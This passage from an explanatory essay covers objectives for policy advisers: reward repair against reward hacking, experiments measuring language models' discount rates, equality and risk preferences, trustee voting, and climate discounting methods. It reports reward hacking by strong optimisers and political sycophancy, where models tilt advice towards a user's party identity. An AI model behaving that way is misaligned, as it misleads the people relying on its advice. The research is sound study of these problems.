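Small networks did reasonably well on the true reward even when they trained on the faulty one, so testing the stability of advice with a weak optimiser could suggest that the choice between the two objectives hardly matters. A stronger optimiser might give very different advice depending on which objective it was trained on.

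### Repairing a reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from the same pandemic reward without political cost and tried to correct it. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the written reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy in the simulator, and ask a judge which outcome is better. In the pandemic simulator, the reference imitates restrictions that governments actually used.
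3. Learn a correction that brings the reward into line with the judgments, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the judge rejected.
4. Train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat.

The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference in all four simulators tested, three of which came from Pan and colleagues. In the pandemic simulator, the method also needed fewer judgments than methods that learn a reward from scratch. The performance of some of those other methods rose and fell as they received more judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in a reward causing large changes in the policy's performance, as in the earlier models where the best policy jumps. Their own method was steadier, but in an insulin treatment simulator, training on the repaired reward for too long made the results worse.

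A program, rather than a person, judged these outcomes. It based its judgments on the true reward, with some random errors, so they all reflected a single objective that the researchers already knew. Two officials who disagreed about political drawbacks would give conflicting judgments, and the method would presumably produce a compromise between them. Collecting more judgments from both would make that compromise more precise without showing which official was right.

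## Experiments with language models asked about policy

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually give policy advice without a written reward that an official could inspect or repair. The agent that chose carbon prices in GCAM-Gym was an exception. Training leaves a model with tendencies to favour earlier or later benefits and richer or poorer people, but the model has no setting for ρ or η. Researchers have to infer their values from the model's answers or impose them through the prompt, the text that the model receives.

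### Time preferences inferred from choices

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (*EconEvals*, 2025) inferred the discount rates of 16 models by telling them to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and another sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

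A single rate described most models fairly well, and newer models tended to be more consistent. Adding a name for the user made no significant difference. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model explained 98% of the variation in the rate.

These rates are weak evidence about how a model would weigh future generations. Someone who can save and borrow at the market rate should take whichever sum is worth more at that rate, however much they care about the future. A model could therefore choose in line with a 5% rate just because 5% is a realistic interest rate. If anyone applied these rates to climate damage, the result would depend heavily on the choice of model. Preventing $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $24 today at 3.8% and 2 cents at 11.4%.

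The rate also depends on the test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard psychological questionnaire that measures impatience as a number k, where a sum D days away counts for 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. Claude and Gemini had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. At those values, $100 in 180 days is worth $78 now to the models and $30 to the people. The rates that Fish and colleagues found for Claude models suggest even more patience, since they make the same $100 worth about $95 to $97. The two tests differ in wording, amounts and possibly model versions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

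*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not discount in a regular way, because their willingness to wait did not change steadily with the reward and the delay. Two of the models with the weakest patterns, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, are small, which may partly explain the disagreement with *EconEvals*.

Prompts can also change a model's time preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that stressed the future or the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards under the future-oriented prompts, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for.

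### Implicit weights on equality and risk

Fish and colleagues also tested how models trade total output against equality. Each model assigned four workers to tasks over 30 periods, with instructions to maximise the company's revenue and minimise differences in pay, but no guidance on how to weigh the two. Paying workers equally meant earning about 30% less than the highest possible revenue. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, 15 of the 16 models scored 0.33 or less, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. A company or government that switches models could therefore change how it weighs output against equality without anyone deciding to.

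A model's average score may not reflect how it behaves in a single run. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A single run could therefore produce an allocation close to either extreme.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured attitudes to risk by asking twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. All the models were risk averse, to degrees that differed between developers. Reordering the options or adding a third that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another. The ranking mostly stayed the same, so these changes affected the choice only when two options were nearly tied. A mistake between nearly tied options matters little by the model's own weighting of risk and return, but it could be much worse for a user who weighs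 them differently.

### Voting for people's long-term interests

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how giving more weight to the future affects a model's political decisions. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Four models then voted on their behalf on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as restricting carbon emissions.

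Each model voted in two roles. As a delegate, it predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for the person, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether the policy would benefit society, and treated the answer as the model's default view.

They used two formulas for the trustee. The first adds up scores for six five-year periods:

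Total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The second combines one short-term and one long-term score:

Total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The parameter α works in opposite directions in the two formulas. When α is 1, the first formula counts all 30 years equally and the second ignores the long term. Fulay and colleagues average over both formulas, and it is unclear from their chart captions whether they reversed one of the scales first. If they didn't, some of the votes they report as long-term gave no weight to later years.

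In the first formula, an α of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% a year, and 0.78 to about 5%. Most of the range from 0 to 1 therefore represents much heavier discounting than anyone defends in the climate debate.

The table shows how often votes on contested issues matched the model's default view.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee weighted towards the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
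| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The largest shift was among Republican voters, whose votes on contested issues matched the default 19% of the time under the delegate and 62% under the trustee. For Democrats, the match rate fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. On the consensus issues, the trustee usually moved votes towards the experts' views. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

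A longer horizon gives the model's own estimates more influence because a biography contains many clues about how someone votes but few about how a policy will affect them in 25 years. For one voter, a Republican who cared for her elderly parents, Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its absence at 75 and 50. Under the second formula, the vote is no if the short term gets more than half the weight and yes if the long term does. The yes vote therefore depends on Claude's guess about her family's medical costs years from now.

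The horizon doesn't explain the whole shift. GPT-4o predicted that another Republican, who was in poor health, would vote against a universal pension. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and no pension at 50 and 40, so yes wins at any α. The vote changed because GPT-4o was estimating what would benefit her instead of how she would vote. The table's percentages combine the effects of this change of task and the longer horizon. Fulay and colleagues report that agreement with the default rises as the trustee gives the long term more weight, but the table doesn't isolate that effect.

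They also tested each proposal in a reversed form, which exposed contradictions. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini always voted to allow genetically modified food, but in 97% of cases it also voted for a proposal not to allow it. In the same role, Claude Haiku voted for the first proposal 100% of the time and for the reversed one 86% of the time. These models may have scored almost any proposal as beneficial. The immigration result also held when the proposal was reversed, with average opposition to reducing immigration rising from 70% to 88%.

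All four models are old, and newer ones may give different percentages. The voters were fictional, so the experiment also can't show whether the trustee's votes would have served anyone's real interests.

### Repeatable budgets for Spain and Germany

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. The prompt gave the budget's size and described the country's main problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, or refugee integration and the cost of the energy transition in Germany. Each model answered six times for each country.

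The table compares the models' average shares with approximate European spending patterns, based on figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Area | Models' average | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% |
| Family and children | 6% | 8–10% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% |

Part of the gap arises because the models also had to fund education, justice and several other areas that the reference shares don't list. But even if a quarter of the budget went to those areas and the rest followed the reference pattern, pensions would still get about 32%.

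Some allocations were highly repeatable. Claude gave pensions in Spain an average of 25.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the six runs. This was the closest any model came to the reference share, but was still about 15 points short. Repeatability varied with the question. In Germany, Claude's pension share ranged from 15% to 26%, and DeepSeek's health share in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%.

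A model can give consistent advice that doesn't suit the country receiving it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for Spain and Germany, even though the prompts described different problems. Only Claude adapted its budget much, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that models can perform worse for countries under-represented in their training data, so their advice could suit those countries even less.

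An actual budget isn't necessarily the right one, and a government might have good reasons to spend more on housing. But pension spending reflects commitments built up over decades, so a government can't quickly cut it by two thirds. A budget that requires such a cut is unsuitable whatever the government's values are.

Asking the same question six times tests repeatability, or how much the answer varies by chance. To test stability, researchers would have to change the value assumptions, for example by telling the model to give more weight to the poorest households or to people not yet born, and measure how much the budget changes.

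### Advice that changes with the user

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to a user's views. They gave 13 models 450 short accounts of events that raised an American policy dispute, and asked for an opinion on each. Some prompts also included a description of the user's political group, an argument for one side, or both. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, then scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

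The next table shows the difference in average score between right-leaning and left-leaning cues for three of the models.

| Model | Political identity only | Stated opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi-K2.5's answers moved strongly towards the politics of the user's group but away from a stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A test that varied only the stated opinion would therefore miss much of the problem.

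When a prompt included both the user's group identity and the position the user argued for, the models' answers shifted less than the sum of the shifts each cue produced alone. When the two cues conflicted, the answers sometimes moved toward the user's identity. For example, when a user from a conservative group argued for a left-leaning position, the answers from Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right.

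The exact sizes are uncertain because language models did the scoring, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers. The prompt also told the model it was writing for a user with the given background, which may have led it to tailor its answers somewhat.

Two ministers from opposing parties could therefore ask the same model the same question and each get advice that suits their politics. If the model used a written objective, they would get the same answer unless one of them changed the objective, and that change would be visible. Adapting to a minister's values can be legitimate, since a government has to choose its value assumptions, but if the model responds only to a party label, its advice rests on a guess about those values.

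### Stating the values in the prompt

Stating the values in the prompt removes some of this guesswork. When Fish and colleagues added the user's preferred interest rate, the 15 models they tested chose correctly between 94% and 100% of the time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried a similar approach for personal advice, using profiles that ranked 19 values. Naming the two most relevant values in the prompt matched the advice to the person better than supplying the whole profile. Self-enhancement values were the hardest to impose.

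Policy advice is harder, because the effect of a discount rate or welfare weight depends on forecasts that the model also supplies. None of these experiments varies only ρ or η in the prompt and measures how the recommended policy changes. For a carbon price, researchers could compare a model's answers with the prices that DICE gives for the same ρ and η, if the prompt also fixed the factual assumptions.

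## Objectives that cannot be checked against outcomes

Comparing a language model's carbon price with the one DICE gives for the same ρ and η would show whether the language model had applied those values correctly. Neither this comparison nor the policy's eventual outcome would show whether the values were right.

### Three obstacles

Suppose a government can spend $100 now to prevent $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Two planners agree on every forecast, including that consumption will grow by 1% a year. One sets ρ at zero and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 1%, so she values the benefit at $370 and recommends the project. The other sets ρ at 2% and η at 2, for a rate of 4%, so he values the benefit at $20 and recommends against it.

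Delay is the most obvious obstacle to finding out who is right. The damage occurs in 2126, too late for governments to use it to correct this decision or the similar ones they will make before then.

If the government pays for the project, nobody will be able to observe, even in 2126, the damage that would have happened without it. Researchers can often get around this problem by comparing groups that received different policies, but a global carbon price has no comparison group because there is only one atmosphere.

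Suppose the planners could inspect both futures today and found that the damage was exactly $1,000. Both had already predicted that, so neither would have a reason to change their mind. They disagree about how much the $1,000 should count, and no outcome would be evidence for either view.

This last obstacle also affects policies with quick results. A randomised trial of a transfer programme might show within a year that every $15 taken from rich households puts $10 in the hands of poor ones. The programme is an improvement only if a dollar for the poor households counts more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the rich ones. Training an AI adviser on thousands of such trials would improve its forecasts, but it could not learn the right welfare weight from the results.

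### Reading the discount rate from markets

Some economists think evidence can settle the discount rate. Nordhaus, for example, holds the descriptive view that analysts should take the rate from the returns investments actually earn. In a passage quoted by Kelleher, he writes that the rates "prescribed by philosophers, economists, or the British government are irrelevant".

The main argument for this view is that the money could be invested instead. If capital earns 4% a year after inflation, $100 invested today grows to about $5,050 in a century. A government that wants to help people in 2126 could leave them that $5,050 instead of preventing $1,000 of damage, and even the planner who discounts at 1% should prefer to do so.

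Nordhaus also describes a scheme in which the present generation gives up nothing because it borrows to pay for emission cuts, and later generations repay the debt. At a return of 4%, borrowing $100 for the project leaves a debt of $5,050 in 2126. The project yields $1,000 that year, so people then are $4,050 worse off. At 2%, the debt is only about $724 and they gain $276. The market return therefore determines whether the project could benefit later generations at no cost to the present one, and working this out doesn't require weighing one generation's welfare against another's.

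On the descriptive view, an analyst can also test ρ and η by putting them into a growth model and checking whether it reproduces observed interest rates and savings rates. Nordhaus (2007) used this test against the Stern Review.

An analyst still has to choose which market to use. The 3% and 7% discount rates in American guidance are meant to match the average returns on safe government debt and on riskier capital. Neither rate comes from an asset that pays out a century from now, since the longest government bonds typically last 30 years.

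Property prices offer some evidence about longer periods. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home outright or lease it for a century or more, and the difference in price reflects what buyers will pay to own it after the lease ends. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) cites research that used these prices to estimate a discount rate of 2.6% for housing income more than 100 years away, compared with an average return on housing of 6%. The $1,000 of prevented damage is worth $77 at the first rate and $3 at the second. But housing has its own risks, so its rate may not suit climate policy.

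### The ethical reply

Stern takes the prescriptive view that choosing ρ and η is an ethical decision. He argues that a generation that will exist has the same claim to ethical attention as the present one. Market returns can show how people treat the future, but not how they ought to treat it.

The philosopher John Broome attacks the argument about other uses of the money more directly. The market return is what the investor receives, and it leaves out harm to everyone else. Most private investment adds to greenhouse gas emissions, so an analyst should subtract the resulting damage from the $5,050. That damage occurs over many years, so adding it up requires deciding how to weigh damage at different times. The analyst needs a discount rate to do this, but the market return was supposed to supply that rate.

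Kelleher considers this a decisive objection to using private returns as the discount rate. He prefers to count the alternative investment explicitly. His method is to list the consumption it displaces now, the consumption it makes possible later and its side effects, then discount them all at one rate.

If the $100 would otherwise go into a fund for people in 2126, the project costs those people $5,050, minus any damage the investment would have caused, and the planner who discounts at 1% will probably reject it. If the government would otherwise spend the $100 on consumption today, the project costs $100 and she accepts it. The market return measures what the government gives up in the first case, which is a factual question. The argument about other uses of the money is therefore only as strong as the chance that someone will invest it and leave it alone for a century.

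Millner and Heal give further reasons why even perfect markets would not reveal the right discount rate. One is that people who aren't born yet don't trade. Suppose each parent counts a child's welfare half as much as their own and saves accordingly. A planner might accept this but also give the child's welfare a direct weight of one quarter, so that it counts three quarters as much as the parent's. Market prices would reflect only the parents' weight of one half. Prices also leave out some preferences of living people. At 70, a person may wish she had saved more at 30, but she can no longer act on that wish.

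Market prices also depend on beliefs, some of which are wrong. Millner and Heal cite evidence that in American counties where fewer people believe in global warming, farmland prices respond less to forecasts of climate change. A discount rate taken from such prices would mix people's values with their factual mistakes.

### An attempt to bring the two views together

Millner and Heal do not think that either side can win this argument. They note that the values of ρ and η vary widely in the survey of economists. With growth of 2% a year, one respondent's values make $1 million in a century worth $1 million today, while another's make it worth $2. Millner and Heal accept that market prices carry useful information but think that thoughtful people can still disagree in good faith. The task is then to combine the ethical views that survive criticism.

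In one of their methods, each planner keeps their own values but admits that they may change their mind, and gives some weight to what their future self would want. Even if planners expect to change their views only about once in 40 years, the discount rates they recommend for the distant future move much closer together. Another method takes a weighted sum of the competing objectives. If growth is steady, the combined discount rate falls over time towards the lowest rate in the group, which would be 1% for the two planners above.

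Several of the methods imply that the discount rate for safe benefits in the distant future should be very low. This result is useful to anyone who accepts that all the views in the group deserve some weight. But it also matters who is in the group, because admitting one very patient person can lower the long-run rate for everybody. No outcome could show whether that person belonged there. Choosing the method is a further value judgment, which belongs with the decision rules for unresolved objectives.

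### Inferring an objective from choices

The descriptive view assumes that an analyst can infer values from behaviour. An objective is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the observable data, but often more than one does.

Suppose a household can pay $100 for insulation that will cut next year's heating bill. It buys if the saving is at least $120 and not otherwise. The household may discount next year's money at 20%, which makes $120 worth exactly $100 today. Or it may discount at 5%, which makes $120 worth about $114, and count the disruption of installation as a further $14 cost. Both objectives produce the same choice for every possible saving next year. If the saving arrived after two years instead of one, the choices could differ, because the household would require $144 under the first objective and $126 under the second.

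Economists have met this problem in models of people who make a sequence of choices. In 1987, John Rust published a model of when a bus company's maintenance superintendent replaced engines. He fixed the discount factor instead of estimating it. He later showed that in such models generally, without further assumptions, a researcher can pick almost any discount factor and find payoffs that explain the same choices.

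*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, 2002) gives a way to recover the discount factor. Roughly, the researcher needs something that changes a person's future prospects without changing what they get from the present choice, like the delay in the insulation example. In 2020, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord gave conditions that are easier to interpret and showed that more than one discount factor may still fit the data. Such methods can measure how impatient people are about their own next few years, but not how much they value the welfare of strangers a century from now, let alone how much they should.

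A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system observes behaviour and tries to work out the reward behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. So they added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring one that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. These rules produce a definite answer, but the observed behaviour doesn't justify them.

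The same difficulty arises in telling ends from means. An observer can tell whether someone eats vegetables for pleasure or for health only when the person could get one without the other, for example when a pill provides the same health benefit. Likewise, if enrolment and jobs always rose together, officials' past decisions to fund training courses can't show which of the two they value.

All these methods also assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). The same behaviour could come from someone who pursues a reward perfectly, someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it, or someone whose habits serve no goal at all. The paper showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the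 problem, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any other. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how people make mistakes.

This matters for discount rates because how much people save is part of the evidence used to estimate them. A person who saves little for retirement may care little about old age, or may care a lot and fail to act on it. Psychological evidence can help distinguish these explanations, for instance if the person regrets not saving or signs up for a plan that forces them to save. But someone still has to decide whether the regret or the spending better reflects what the person values.

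### How wrong could the inferred objective be?

An adviser can sometimes do its job without identifying a unique objective. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the set of all rewards that fit the available feedback. Most existing methods pick one reward from this set and treat it as the true one. The paper's method instead calculates the largest error each possible answer could lead to under any reward in the set, then chooses the answer for which this error is smallest.

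In their example, a simulated person, Alice, travels along a three-lane road and values the objects she passes. A ball is worth 0.7 to her, a square 0.1 and a triangle 0.2, but the system isn't given these values. It has to use six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

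The rewards that fit this feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A system that picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by up to 1.64, if it picked one end of the range and the truth was at the other. The range also includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which way of steering Alice prefers.

The same calculation applies to the two planners. If any discount rate from 1% to 4% is acceptable, the project's net value lies between −$80 and $270. The midpoint is $95, which could be off by as much as $175. The range would show an official that the discount rate determines whether the net value is positive or negative, which a single estimate of $95 would hide.

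Lazzati and Metelli can guarantee the maximum error only if the true reward is in the set. If Alice's demonstrations were much worse than the system assumed, or if nobody had proposed the right discount rate, the error could be larger. The example is also a small proof of concept in which the system knew exactly how the road and the policies worked.

### What people can still check

Researchers can test forecasts and individual parts of a model long before 2126. They can compare next year's emissions with the forecast, or compare a simple climate model with a detailed one, as Folini and colleagues did when they found the errors in DICE-2016. Such tests can remove mistakes that look like disagreements about values. But a good match with past data doesn't single out one model. In *Sensitivity auditing*, a set of slides on the use of models in policy, Saltelli (2011) draws on the historian of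 science Naomi Oreskes, who argues that evidence can support a model of a natural system but never verify it, and notes that several models can fit the same data. Models that agree about the warming so far may therefore disagree about the damage at 4 °C, which nobody has observed.

We can also check whether a government is consistent, for example whether it applies η between people alive today as well as between generations. Millner and Heal find that governments that claim to follow the market are often inconsistent too, because they use one constant rate even though market rates almost always vary with the length of the loan. An inconsistency shows that some part of the approach has to change, but not which part. A government can also be consistent and still be wrong. Both planners apply their values consistently, yet they can't both be right about the project.

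Analysts can also ask whether people accept what an objective implies. Millner and Heal describe a transfer of $1 to someone from a person who consumes twice as much. The largest share of the dollar that can be lost on the way, if the transfer is still to be worthwhile, is

1 − 2^(−η)

Someone who would tolerate a loss of at most 25% has an η of about 0.4, and someone who would tolerate up to 75% has an η of 2. People who don't know what η means can react to these percentages instead.

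Nordhaus attacked Stern's discounting for an implication he found absurd, in a passage that the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes. He imagined a flaw in the climate that would destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 on. By his calculation, the Stern Review's method would justify spending about $7 trillion today, or 15% of the world's yearly consumption, to remove the flaw.

Many people would agree with him, but ρ may not be the reason. With an η of 1, a constant population and Stern's ρ of 0.1%, about half the value of removing the flaw comes from years after 2890. Someone could reject the $7 trillion because they doubt the factual assumption that anyone can predict damage so far ahead. The people who would suffer the damage also can't give their opinion, so a test of acceptance mostly records the views of the present generation, which would have to pay.

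Finally, anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which can reveal errors in arithmetic or theory. The Mercatus Center writes that, at a discount rate of 7%, 10,000 lives saved 100 years from now are worth about one life today, but the correct figure is about 12. Millner and Heal reject the claim that consistent planning over time requires adding up discounted welfare. That formula needs further assumptions, such as that the relative value of consumption in any two years doesn't depend on consumption in other years.

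Logic can also show that some demands conflict. The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking of infinitely long futures can both treat all generations equally and count every gain that harms nobody as an improvement. A planner therefore has to give up at least one of these properties, but the proof doesn't help decide which.

### Do the models give false precision?

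The American economist Robert Pindyck thinks these problems make integrated assessment models close to useless for choosing policy. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he argued that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, including the discount rate, even though these inputs greatly affect the social cost of carbon. He also argued that the damage functions had no real basis in theory or data, and that the models provided no useful information about the risk of catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem. Their precise-looking results give a false impression of knowledge. Saltelli's slides include a similar 1981 warning from the hydrologists George Hornberger and Robert Spear that a modeller can adjust a complex model to produce "virtually any desired behaviour".

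Pindyck nonetheless supports a carbon tax. He proposed that analysts use rough estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, much as Cold War planners had to think about nuclear war without a reliable model of it.

John Weyant, who directs Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, defended the models in a 2017 article published alongside a further critique by Pindyck. He argued that they have produced useful insights into how the economy, the energy system and the climate interact, despite large uncertainties. Modellers at the forum had long described their aim as insight rather than numbers. On this view, a model shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and its output isn't a measurement.

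Pindyck's criticism is strongest against a single official figure, such as $51 a tonne, when the people who use it don't see the assumptions behind it. It is weaker against runs that change only a few assumptions and report the difference. Nordhaus's run of DICE with Stern's ρ and η, for example, is informative even if neither carbon price was accurate. But a government that sets a carbon tax needs a number as well as an insight, and Weyant's defence doesn't supply a number that people with different values would accept. Pindyck's alternative doesn't supply such a number either, because a rough estimate of a catastrophe in 2126 avoids a doubtful damage function but still leaves someone to decide how much it should count today.

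## Choosing a policy without settling the objective

Governments have to choose a climate policy, even if that policy is to do nothing, before anyone settles how much a catastrophe in 2126 should count today. An adviser can average the rival objectives, minimise the largest regret, keep every option that is best under at least one objective, or ask somebody before acting, and these rules can give different advice.

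### Two ways to compromise

In the abatement model with steadily rising costs, cutting x units of emissions costs 5x² dollars now and prevents 1,000x dollars of damage in 100 years. The best cut is therefore 100 times the discount factor. Suppose three officials accept this model but discount at 1%, 2% and 3% a year. Their discount factors are 0.370, 0.138 and 0.052, so they want to cut 37.0, 13.8 and 5.2 units.

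Averaging means choosing the policy with the highest mean net benefit across the three objectives. Here the adviser can use the mean discount factor, 0.187, and cut 18.7 units. A single planner with a discount rate of about 1.7% would make the same cut.

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Regret grows with the square of the gap between discount factors, so the largest regret always comes from one of the two extreme rates. The minimax regret policy therefore uses the factor halfway between theirs, 0.211, which gives a cut of 21.1 units and corresponds to a rate of about 1.6%.

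| Policy | Units cut | Loss if 1% is right ($) | Loss if 2% is right ($) | Loss if 3% is right ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at 1% | 37.0 | 0 | 2,684 | 5,046 |
| Best at 2% | 13.8 | 2,684 | 0 | 370 |
| Best at 3% | 5.2 | 5,046 | 370 | 0 |
| Averaging | 18.7 | 1,677 | 118 | 905 |
| Minimax regret | 21.1 | 1,262 | 265 | 1,262 |

Both compromises give the cut that would be best at a rate below the mean of 2%. The best cut depends on the discount factor, which rises by 0.232 when the rate goes from 2% to 1% but falls by only 0.086 when it goes from 2% to 3%. The most patient official therefore shifts the compromise more than the least patient one does. The official at 2% keeps the average slightly closer to her own preferred cut, but she has no effect on minimax regret because her loss is never the largest.

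A compromise can still do badly. If 3% is right, the government can gain at most $135. The averaging policy would leave it about $770 worse off than doing nothing, and the minimax policy about $1,130 worse off.

Averaging also needs a weight for each objective, either a probability or a share of the vote. If a second official who discounts at 1% joins the group and all four members have equal weight, the averaged policy is equivalent to using a discount rate of 1.5%. Minimax regret needs no weights, so its equivalent rate stays at 1.6%, but a new extreme changes it a lot. If the newcomer discounts at 0.1% instead, the equivalent rate falls to 0.7% under minimax regret and to 1.0% under averaging.

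### Averaging and declining discount rates

The further away a benefit is, the closer the average comes to the most patient official's valuation. Averaging the three discount factors is equivalent to using a single rate of just under 2% for a benefit 10 years away, 1.8% at 50 years, 1.7% at 100 years and 1.4% at 300 years. The official who discounts at 1% accounts for two thirds of the average at 100 years and 95% at 300, because the other two place almost no value on a benefit 300 years away.

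Martin Weitzman proved the general result in 1998: with uncertainty about a constant discount rate, the rate for the far future falls towards the lowest one considered possible. In 2001 he applied this to the answers from his survey of economists. He fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that allows only positive values, which gives the rate for year t as

r(t) = 1.78 / (45.1 + t)

The discount rate starts at 3.9% and falls to 1.2% by year 100. On this schedule, $1,000 of damage in a century is worth about $125 today, compared with about $20 if the rate stayed constant at the economists' average.

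A declining discount rate can make a government reverse its own plans. Suppose that a project will cost $100 in year 100 and return $101.70 a year later. Seen from today, the three officials' averaged rate between those two years is about 1.4%, so the project is worth planning. If the government of year 100 weights the officials equally again, its rate for the coming year is about 2%, and it cancels the project. It would have to give the impatient officials less weight as time passes to keep to the plan.

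Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated how much averaging matters when the views come from the general public. They converted survey answers about patience and risk from 79,273 people in 76 countries into values of ρ and η, and calculated a social cost of carbon for each person. The average of these costs was $30.50 per tonne of carbon, 5.6 times the $5.40 they got from a single calculation with the average ρ and η. This ratio, which they call the "Weitzman premium", ranged from 2.7 to 195 when they varied the other assumptions. It was highest with a damage function in which warming is beneficial at first and harmful later, so that impatient people give more weight to the benefits and patient people to the harms.

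(Both costs are low, at about $8 and $1.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Dong and colleagues assumed that people become less vulnerable to the climate as they get richer, and their average respondent was less patient than the economists in earlier surveys.)

Most of the premium comes from a small group of very patient people. The median cost of carbon was $7, and 77% of respondents had a figure below the average. A vote on the carbon price would therefore give a much lower figure than averaging, even though both methods count everyone equally.

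The result also depends on the shape of the patient end of the distribution, where the data are weakest. With independent gamma distributions for ρ and η, the cost was $13.20 instead of $30.50. In a version that allowed ρ and η to be correlated, the discount rate became negative well before 2100 and the cost was infinite. The survey asked about private choices over periods of up to a year. Dong and colleagues assumed that people who are patient about their own money are also patient about public policy over centuries, but they could not test this. The evidence that disagreement raises the averaged cost of carbon is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so by a factor of 5.6.

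### The unit changes the answer

Even the claim that disagreement favours patience depends on the unit in which the adviser adds up gains and losses. The losses in the first table are in today's dollars. An adviser could convert them to dollars of 2126 by dividing each official's losses by that official's discount factor. This would not change how any official ranks the policies, but it would change how much weight each official's losses get relative to the others'. A loss of $100 today becomes $270 in 2126 for the official who discounts at 1% and $1,922 for the official who discounts at 3%.

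The adviser could also express each loss as a share of the most the government can gain at that official's rate, so every official's best policy scores 100%. The next table gives the single discount rate that would lead to the same cut in each case.

| Unit | Averaging | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Today's dollars | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Dollars in 100 years | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Share of the attainable gain | 2.7% | 2.4% |

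In 2004, the economist Christian Gollier pointed out the difference between the first two rows, showing that averaging future values instead of present values makes the discount rate rise over time. He and Weitzman then showed in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010) that both methods give the same declining rate once a planner allows for how rich people will be in each possible future. But this result applies to a planner who has one utility function and doesn't know what capital will earn. The three officials agree about the facts but differ in their values, so they have no shared utility function with which to adjust for future wealth.

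Today's dollars are a reasonable choice, since the government pays for the cuts today and all three officials value that cost equally. But this choice changes the averaged rate by more than half a percentage point.

### Minimax regret in climate models

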